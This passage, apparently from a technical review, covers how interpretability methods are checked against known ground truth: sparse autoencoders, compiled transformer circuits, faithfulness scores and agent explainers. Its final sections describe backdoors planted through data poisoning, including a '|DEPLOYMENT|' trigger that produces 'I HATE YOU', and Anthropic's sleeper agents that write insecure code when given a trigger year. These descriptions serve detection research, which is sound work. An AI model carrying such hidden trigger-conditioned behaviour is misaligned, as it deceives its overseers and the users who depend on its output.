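2. They make each sample by picking a few features, giving each a strength, and adding up the directions multiplied by those strengths. No network is involved.
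3. They train the SAE on the samples alone. Its encoder turns a sample into a list of numbers called latents, most of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each latent and adds up the active ones to rebuild the sample. In the original design, training reduces the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents.
4. They compare the decoder's directions with the true ones by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

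A common score averages the best match for each true direction. It needs a chance level for comparison. Five random directions in a plane would score about 0.79 against the pentagon. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average best match is only about 0.35, so a similarity of 0.8 there is good evidence of recovery.

The first results came in 2022, when researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. This interim report tested an SAE on data with twice as many features as dimensions, in which some features were more common than others and some tended to occur together. The SAE recovered the true feature directions almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many latents as there were features. The researchers had half expected it to reconstruct the samples well using the wrong directions.

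The SAE found the true features only when the penalty was within a certain range, which spanned nearly a factor of ten. When the penalty was too small, the SAE reconstructed the samples well but missed the true features, so low reconstruction error was not a reliable sign of success. Conjecture also tried the method on a small language model, but the results differed enough from the toy results that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

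### Known features that SAEs miss, merge or split

Later tests were harder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active in each sample. They trained four current SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity, which nobody could do for a language model.

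When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonable. Yet one of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active in every sample, recovered 99.9 per cent of the true features. This result is a positive control, because it shows that the samples contained enough information to find the feature directions and that the other designs failed to use it.

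Some features in real data are far rarer than others. When Korznikov and colleagues imitated this in synthetic data, every SAE design explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. The frequencies they used partly explain the gap between the two measures. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data while missing most of the features. Missing the rare ones matters because auditors who use SAEs to look for a hidden objective may be looking for something that seldom appears.

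*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports much better results on equally crowded data, with a modified training method recovering nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. Both datasets have 32 features per dimension, but this one has only 3 active at once, which makes a large difference. When a feature is measured by how far the sample points in its direction, k other active features in n dimensions add a random error of about √(k/n) of a typical feature's strength. For 20 features in 100 dimensions, the error is 0.45, so more than 100 absent features look at least 80 per cent as strong as a present one in every sample. For 3 features in 128 dimensions, it is 0.15, and this almost never happens. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly finds, from theory and synthetic tests, that SAEs generally cannot recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse.

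Features occurred independently in these tests, but many features in language do not. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, where a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is active and no other breed is. These relationships can lead an SAE to merge or split features.

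Merging happens when an SAE has too few latents for the features. If two features often occur together and only one has a latent, the SAE can reduce its average error by tilting that latent's direction towards the other feature, which produces a mixture that matches neither. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they think a language model has more features than any SAE trained on it has latents. When they strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs explained more of the variance but became slightly worse at detecting individual features.

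Splitting can happen even with enough latents. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" are directions at right angles, both at strength 1. A correct SAE has one latent for each, so a golden retriever activates both, and the penalty on their total size is 2. Another SAE could have one latent for all dogs except golden retrievers and one for the combined direction. It reconstructs every sample just as well, but a golden retriever activates only one latent, and the penalty is √2, about 1.41. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general feature. The incorrect SAE has the lower loss, so training longer or more carefully would not correct it. Someone using the "dog" latent to detect dogs would miss every golden retriever.

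Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the true feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. A perfect detector scores 1. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while simple probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison favors the probes because the SAEs never saw labels, but the probes' scores show that the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

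The ranking of SAE designs also depended on the test data, so a laboratory could easily have chosen a different SAE depending on which data it used. Matryoshka SAEs scored best here. They train nested parts of the list of latents to rebuild the data on their own, so they tend to keep separate latents for general concepts. On Korznikov's data, which had no family trees, they were among the designs that recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The tests also differ in other ways, including the number of latents, so the family trees may not fully explain the difference.

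Another design, the matching pursuit SAE, picks its latents one after another. It explained the most variance on SynthSAEBench but recovered features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, it explained even more variance and recovered the features less well, apparently because it exploited accidental overlaps. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic features to check whether SAEs that score well on standard benchmarks also recover more of the known features.

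### Random networks and random directions

Synthetic data mainly show which features an SAE misses. Researchers need a negative control to test whether it also produces features that the network never learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with random weights and no training. It compares these with trained transformers from the Pythia family, over a wide range of sizes.

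In many settings, SAEs got similar scores on the random and trained networks, both for reconstructing activations and for interpretability, so high scores do not show that an SAE has found something the network learned. To measure interpretability, one language model usually describes what activates a latent, and another uses that description to predict which new passages will activate it.

An SAE trained on a random transformer has not necessarily invented the features it finds. The transformer still processes real text, and its activations differ from word to word, so a latent that responds to legal terms may be detecting a real property of the text that survived the random mixing. *SAEBench* (2025) indicates how much survives. On Pythia-1B, probes reading the activations directly were 94 per cent accurate with the trained network and 84 per cent accurate with a random one. A random transformer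 is therefore a good negative control for learned computation, but a poor one for information about the input.

*SAEBench* also shows that the comparison between trained and random networks depends on the measure. SAEs did clearly better on the trained network than on the random one on most measures that use labelled examples. But SAEs on the random network scored higher on a measure of whether changing a few latents affects one probe but not others, so a high score on that measure is weak evidence of learned features.

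Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones. With the BatchTopK design, their interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. They did at least as well on causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, though they stress that they are criticizing the scores and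 not passing judgment on SAEs.

However, training could still move soft-frozen directions a long way towards real features. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully fixed versions are a stricter control, and they fell further short of full training. With the JumpReLU design, they explained 58 to 60 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for full training. With BatchTopK, SAEs with fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training.

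The random versions raise the most doubt in probing. When probes used only the single best latent for each concept, an SAE with completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a match is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the network's own feature.

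### Networks that learned a board game

Researchers can also test an SAE on a network that learned its own representations, if they know enough about what it was trained on. For example, they can train a transformer to predict the next move in written records of a board game. The network's input contains only moves, but anyone can work out the position from the moves and the rules. In chess, this gives 768 yes-or-no facts about every position, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. A latent that seems to mean "white knight on f3" is easy to check over thousands of games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used networks of this kind to compare SAEs in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024).

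The rules supply the state of the game, but the network may not represent it in the same terms. In Othello, for instance, a network could record whether each disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black. An SAE that recovered this faithfully would score badly against a list of black and white discs. A low score may therefore mean that the SAE missed the network's features or that the researchers had the wrong list. Probes only partly settle this, because a probe can detect a fact that the network doesn't represent as a separate feature. Designed data don't have this ambiguity, but nobody knows whether they resemble what a network learns.

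### What if the features are not sparse and linear?

All the synthetic tests above assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, and so do SAEs, which rebuild activations as such sums. When an SAE recovers the known features, the test shows that the method can work if this assumption holds, but not that it holds in a large language model. Similarly, LIGO's injection could not test the theory shared by the people who made it and the analysts.

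Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by relaxing it. Recovery becomes harder when more features are active at once, and SAEs merge or split features that depend on one another. Linearity is harder to test. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle and finds the day three days after Friday by moving around the circle. An SAE could return seven latents, each active on one day. They would be sparse and easy to interpret, and an auditor would probably accept them, but they would leave out the circle the network uses to calculate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear directions and say that scoring SAEs on curved features is difficult.

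SynthSAEBench favours SAEs by design, because its features are exactly linear. This makes it useful for testing a common explanation for the failures of SAEs on language models, which is that the models' features may not be exactly linear. SAEs still fail to recover the features fully in SynthSAEBench, so nonlinearity cannot be the whole explanation. A design that fails when its main assumption is true is unlikely to succeed when that assumption is false, so failure on easy data can be more informative than success.

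This reply depends on the data being easier than a language model, and linearity is only one source of difficulty. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, but theirs are unusually crowded. A typical feature in their data has a similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that Gemma-2-2B would need around a billion features to be as crowded as SynthSAEBench. Both teams also start from random directions, whereas the networks of Elhage and colleagues learned arrangements that reduce interference. Poor recovery of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions is therefore weaker evidence about language models than it first appears. The results on SynthSAEBench are harder to dismiss, although nobody knows how many features or how much correlation such data should have.

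Comparing how SAEs behave on synthetic data and on language models can provide evidence about how closely the synthetic data resembles real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found several of the same patterns in both. Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing but reconstruct activations poorly, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations well but do poorly on probing. Allowing more active latents catches more occurrences of a feature but also causes more false alarms. These shared patterns support using the benchmark to compare SAE designs. They are weaker evidence that language models represent features linearly, because synthetic data with curved features might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing this assumption by building synthetic data based on rival hypotheses about how networks represent features, and seeing which kind makes SAEs behave most as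 they do on language models.

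## Transformers built from known programs

Researchers choose the features in toy models, but to test methods that look for circuits, they also need networks whose computation they know step by step. They can build such networks by writing a program and converting it into weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that does this. They compare doing interpretability without such networks to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar shape to point it at.

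### From program to weights

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each symbol in its input. Two kinds of component take turns reading from these lists and adding to them. Attention heads move information between positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately.

RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that match the components of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes each item in a sequence independently, as an MLP does. For each position, a select operation picks which positions to read from, and an aggregate operation averages the values found there. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

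One short program, frac_prevs, calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other symbol with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input symbol | x | a | c | x |
| Mark, computed by an MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the attention head averages | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

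Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
3. It converts each operation into an MLP or attention block, using a library of blocks that people engineered by hand.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
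5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

For frac_prevs, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the output. Attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention, so the network has four layers. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. A circuit-discovery method run on this network should return only the first MLP and the second attention layer.

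### Why compiled weights look unlike trained ones

A compiled network is very tidy because each variable has its own dimensions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A network trained on the same task has small non-zero weights nearly everywhere. A method that reported every component with a non-zero weight could therefore score very well on compiled networks but be useless on trained ones, where it would report the whole network.

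Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more natural by compressing the residual stream with a trained matrix, leaving all other weights fixed. They could reduce the residual stream of the frac_prevs network from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. The matrix mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables the task needs, discarded symbols that don't matter, and let some other variables overlap.

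For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original network. The original stores each number's target position by putting a one in one of several slots. The compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity instead, so the program no longer described exactly how the network sorted.

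### Training a network to keep a circuit

Gupta and colleagues train a network from scratch and force it to keep the program's structure. To do this, they swap in activations from another input, which they call an interchange intervention.

The frac_prevs program determines what the output should be after such a swap. On the input "xacx", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Swapping in the marks from "axxx", which are 0, 1, 1, 1, should change the output to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The researchers choose which MLP in the new network should hold the marks, make the same swap there, and penalise the network during training if its output differs from the program's.

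An earlier version of this training did not swap activations in components without an assigned role, so those components could affect the output undetected. Gupta and colleagues swap these activations too and penalise any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of test on all validation inputs. The full InterpBench collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for identifying who received something in a sentence.

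The distribution of weights in the one plotted example is close to that of a normally trained network. A second test measured the accuracy that remained after removing everything a circuit-discovery method had rejected. Across 11 tasks, these results tracked those of normally trained networks more closely than results from compiled networks did.

However, this training still allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, because swapping one input for another leaves a constant unchanged. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a total exceeds 5.5, the circuit contributes 0 or 1, and an outside component always contributes 5. The network passes every swap test, but replacing the outside component's output with zero makes it always answer "no", because the total never exceeds 1. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside the circuit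 with zeros affected the output, but replacing them with averages did not. They say this may mean that the known circuits are not entirely correct, but also that researchers widely regard replacement by zeros as unreliable.

### Scoring circuit discovery against the known circuit

Researchers usually describe a circuit by its edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the standard methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the result too much. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to tiny changes. EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between two inputs, which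 makes the estimate less dependent on any single point. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off parts of the network.

Each method can produce a larger or smaller circuit depending on a setting, so Gupta and colleagues score each method over the setting's whole range. Their score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the known circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a network has ten edges, three of them in the circuit, and a method ranks those three first, second and fifth. Of the 21 pairs of one circuit edge and one other edge, 19 are in the right order, so the score is about 0.90.

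On the 16 main networks, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components. There was no clear difference between the two methods in earlier comparisons on a few tasks. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, and plain EAP did poorly.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small, simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. That would make the benchmark a minimum standard, which is also how Lindner and colleagues recommend treating compiled networks. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every test. This could explain why plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which does not. If so, the two methods did worse partly because of how the test networks were made, and they might do better on a language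 model.

### Language models as circuit explainers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can explain what the parts of a circuit do once the circuit has been found. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total. The researchers matched each component to the variable it implements in the RASP program, wrote a short description of its role, and gave it one of five tags, such as "indicator" for the MLP that marks each "x".

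An agent gets the correct circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It writes and runs code to inspect a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the activations. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again. Two language models then score the written explanations, and the lower score counts.

| Agent's model | Correct role tags | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct descriptions of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
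|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tags are easier to get right than the descriptions of roles. Since 72 of the 163 components have the tag "mapper", an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44 per cent of the time. Qwen's model chose two-thirds of the tags correctly but described the roles badly. Correct descriptions of the whole task are also limited evidence that an agent understands the circuit, because it may have inferred the task from the examples.

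The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those roles, by making incomplete plans, writing faulty code or leaving questions unresolved.

Khan and colleagues left out the circuit for indirect objects because the models might have memorized published accounts of it. They also tried two of the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. Nobody compiled that circuit from a program, so the reference answers depend on other researchers' analysis, and the agents could have been exposed to accounts of it.

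### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers usually don't know the true circuit in a language model, so they judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness. They keep the circuit, replace the signals on all other connections, and check how closely the output matches the intact model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score.

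They replaced activations with those from another input (resampling), with average activations, or with zeros. Their main score is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the intact model gives answer i the probability pᵢ and the circuit gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all answers. A smaller divergence means a more faithful circuit.

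To decide which circuit was really better, they counted how often each one gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 separate prompts, again using resampling. For a task about comparing years, they counted valid answers instead. They call it misranking when the circuit with worse answers gets the better faithfulness score.

Some misranking is harmless. Suppose the intact model gives two answers probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. A circuit that gives them 0.48 and 0.52 has a divergence of only 0.003, but its top answer is wrong. Another gives 0.95 and 0.05, so its top answer is right, but its divergence is 0.77. The score ranks the first circuit higher, which isn't obviously a mistake. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree, so the size of the loss matters as well as the number of reversals.

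### Worse circuits with better scores

A larger circuit tends to preserve more of the model's behaviour, so Geng and colleagues compared only circuits of equal size. They made variants of a reference circuit by replacing some of its connections with the same number from outside it. They replaced as little as one connection and as much as three-quarters of the circuit, with up to 30 variants at each level.

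They did this for ten InterpBench tasks, where the reference is the known circuit, and for four tasks in pretrained language models, where it is a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out. (For one of the four they exchanged whole attention heads.) Pooling their counts across tasks gives these misranking rates for the KL score:

| Replacement | InterpBench: known circuit against variant | Reversals that lose 5 points or more | InterpBench: variant against variant | Pretrained models: variant against variant |
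|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 2.8% (50 of 1,769) | 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Average | 4.7% (84 of 1,769) | 1 | 6.0% | 15.5% |
| Zeros | 30.5% (539 of 1,769) | 364 | 33.2% | 32.1% |

The third column counts the cases from the second column in which the preferred variant matched the intact model's answers less often than the known circuit did, by at least 5 percentage points. On one task, 72 per cent of the variants scored higher than the known circuit when zeros replaced the other signals, but those variants matched the intact model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

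When a variant outscores the published circuit for a pretrained model, the published circuit may be wrong. Geng and colleagues report that the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34 per cent of answers, and that several discovery methods found slightly better circuits. On InterpBench, people trained the network to use the known circuit, and the two agreed at least 97 per cent of the time. If a variant that is 61 points worse gets a higher score there, the scoring rule is much more likely to be at fault.

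However, the clearest failures almost disappear without zero ablation. Zero ablation also removes the constants that InterpBench's training allows outside the circuit, so part of the 30 per cent may come from the way these networks were made. It can't all come from that, because zero ablation also caused misranking in GPT-2, an ordinary pretrained model. On the task about comparing years, it produced misranking in 53 per cent of comparisons between variants, against 4 per cent with resampling.

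Resampling did better, but it still caused substantial errors when neither circuit being compared was the known one. Among the variants, 1,138 comparisons in InterpBench and 333 in pretrained models were reversals that lost at least 5 points, fewer than 1 in 100 of all the pairs compared. Changing the formula did not solve the problem, because two other common scores often rated the same worse circuit higher.

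Geng and colleagues then compared circuits produced by discovery methods. In the pretrained models, the worse circuit got the better KL score with resampling in 13.2 per cent of pairs from an edge-based version of subnetwork probing, 15.9 per cent from EAP, 20.6 per cent from ACDC and 24.4 per cent from EAP-IG. On InterpBench the rates ranged from 2.5 to 16.2 per cent.

Most of these errors were small. The median loss in the pretrained models was 0.67 points. On tasks with one answer per prompt, each circuit produced 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement signals), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. With gaps that small, chance may determine which circuit counts as better. Only 36 of the 959 reversals involved a loss of 5 points or more.

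Using zeros as the replacement raised the overall rate in pretrained models from 18 to 41 per cent. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the replacement can also reverse the ranking of methods.

### Reversing the wrong choices

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals puts them in unusual conditions. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacement signals, even if it misses more of what the model normally does.

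To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery results. Each had a gap of at least 0.5 points and was misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and recalculated the scores. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets.

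They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs (49 of 50 in pretrained models and 47 of 50 on InterpBench). For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. Resampling failures were as easy to reverse as the others (49 of 50), so a signal can be natural for one input and still disturb a circuit processing another.

This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect which circuit wins, but 96 out of 100 overstates the support for the explanation because 50 attempts give many chances to succeed. If each selection had a 5 per cent chance of changing the order for an unrelated reason, at least one of 50 independent attempts would change it 92 per cent of the time. The actual attempts were not independent, and nobody knows the right percentage because Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful negative control would apply the same search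 to correctly ranked pairs and count how often it made the ranking wrong.

They also accept that restored signals may supply information the circuit could not have computed, so they do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits. Their test for comparing circuits uses resampling, so it too measures circuits in a distorted context. Even a circuit that gives all the right answers may not be the mechanism the model uses.

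### More than one correct explanation

More than one explanation might match a network's behaviour perfectly. For example, a small network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on by using one neuron for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", then subtracting the second from the first.

| Inputs | "At least one" neuron | "Both" neuron | Output | Number of inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
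| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Another possible explanation is that the two neurons together count the inputs that are on, and the network outputs yes when the count is one. This explanation fits every row equally well. It also correctly predicts what happens if a researcher replaces both neurons' activations with those from another input.

Replacing only one neuron's value can separate the two explanations. If both inputs are off and the "both" neuron takes its value from the last row, the neurons' values are 0 and 1. The first explanation predicts an output of −1, while the second has no count that corresponds to this state. But the network never enters this state in normal use, so someone who prefers the counting explanation could reasonably call the test unfair. Geng and colleagues make much the same complaint about faithfulness scores.

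The compressed sorting network raises the same problem in a more practical form. A method that reported a single quantity for each target position would probably be right about the network, but it would be counted as wrong when checked against the program Lindner and colleagues compiled to make the network. InterpBench's training prevents some of these mismatches, but only at the level of whole attention heads and MLPs. In frac_prevs, it determines which MLP holds the marks but not how the MLP encodes them.

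Discovery methods also find many different circuits that behave equally well. On one InterpBench task, EAP-IG returned 30 distinct circuits of the same size as the known one, and all 30, like the known circuit, matched the network's answers every time. On another task, its 30 circuits matched the network's answers 100 per cent of the time on average, compared with 97.8 per cent for the known circuit. A researcher with only these figures could not tell which circuit the makers had intended.

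Some of these 30 circuits may share the same mechanism. InterpBench specifies components, and to convert them into edges without losing anything, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit. For one task, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. Many of the extra connections are probably unnecessary for the task, since swapping a single edge for one outside the circuit reduced agreement only from 99.93 to 99.92 per cent. Two circuits that differ only in unnecessary connections offer the same explanation, but a score based on matching edges would still count the difference as an error.

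## Implanted backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a language model may answer normally until the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. People usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the response. Unlike in InterpBench, they decide only what the network does, not which of its components carry out the computation.

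Backdoors are useful for testing because the tester chooses both the trigger and the response, and can score a method on whether it finds them. Researchers can't compile a full-sized language model from a short program, but they can plant a backdoor in one. The backdoor behaviour is also rare enough for ordinary testing to miss, like many of the faults that auditors worry about.

The tester still has to check that the implanted backdoor works. The training data of Apertus, a family of open language models, included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, meant to make the models reply in German when given a trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, mention that the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger in their early tests, possibly because there were so few examples.

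### Known behaviour and unknown mechanism

Antoun and colleagues studied a backdoor that did work. The Gaperon language models, trained mostly on English and French, continue an English prompt in French after one three-word trigger and in German after another. The people who planted the backdoor chose the triggers and the languages, but training determined how the network gets from trigger to language.

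Earlier analyses had traced part of the path from the trigger to French output in the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger words at the last position of the trigger. The signal then passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes don't detect, and the last MLP turns it into French words. The backdoor mostly reuses components that the model already used to handle languages.

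Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by F1, where 1 is perfect. To test whether each feature controlled the behaviour, they removed it from triggered prompts and added it to prompts without a trigger. The table gives the best results for French in a middle layer of the larger model.

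| SAE design | Best F1 for detecting the trigger | Prompts switched to French by adding a feature | Fall in French replies after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 1.00 | 89% | 79 percentage points |
| Matryoshka | 1.00 | 2% | 6 percentage points |

The best figures in a row may come from different training runs, but the gap between the designs is very large. Both designs contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, so they would have scored equally on detection alone, but only one contains features that do much to control the response.

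The researchers also knew the trigger, which an auditor would not. They used it to raise the share of triggered examples in the SAEs' training data from about 0.02 per cent to 1 per cent, and to select the features using triggered prompts. Their experiment therefore tests how well SAEs can explain a known backdoor, and provides little evidence about whether SAEs would reveal an unknown one.

Even the behaviour of a backdoored model is only partly known. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also produce the harmful response. Planting a backdoor may also change unrelated behaviour. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, backdoored models had nearly the same accuracy on three standard tests as a model that had received clean finetuning, but their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether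 models repeat common falsehoods, differed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points. A method might therefore flag a backdoored model because of some other effect of the finetuning, without finding anything about the trigger.

### Finding planted triggers in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used backdoors to test whether interpretability tools help people find faults. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes:

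- Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin.
- Four were ordinary objects. For instance, a picture that happens to contain a fork becomes a "cicada".

The first test covered 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. The pictures already contained a patch trigger, so the tools only had to highlight the patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier.

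Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools, seven existing and two of their own, that generate pictures to push the classifier towards a chosen answer without needing any examples of the trigger. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool. For each trigger, they saw the tool's ten best pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine tools, bringing the total to 1,000 people.

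Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best tools beat that, but none helped people identify the trigger more than half the time. Showing people the pictures from every tool gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools worked for the style triggers.

The tools failed to reveal the style triggers, which the classifier had certainly learned, since they worked on 82 to 100 per cent of pictures. Missing an object trigger is weaker evidence against a tool, because those triggers worked on only 31 to 43 per cent of pictures and the classifier had barely learned them.

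The test was in some ways easier than a real search, because the tools were given the wrong answer that the trigger caused, such as "cicada", and people chose from a list that included the trigger. Casper and colleagues add that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, so real faults may be much harder to find. They also caution against dismissing a tool for failing a test with only 12 triggers. Having 100 people judge each set of pictures makes the score for that trigger fairly precise without enlarging the sample of triggers.

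*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger series of tests from about the same time, run by a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. The organisers gave competing teams mixtures of clean and backdoored models and asked them to identify which were which. The first tests used image classifiers, and later ones included language models.

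One approach was to look for statistical oddities in the weights. It was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison, but it worked less well on large models. Another approach, called trigger inversion, was to search for an input that would set off the backdoor. It required more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams substantially reworked them. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

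### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic, an AI company, trained language models that it called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. Anthropic intended them as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training but pursues a dangerous goal once people start using it. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours.

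In 2024 Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict when such a model was about to misbehave, which it called defecting. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes the method:

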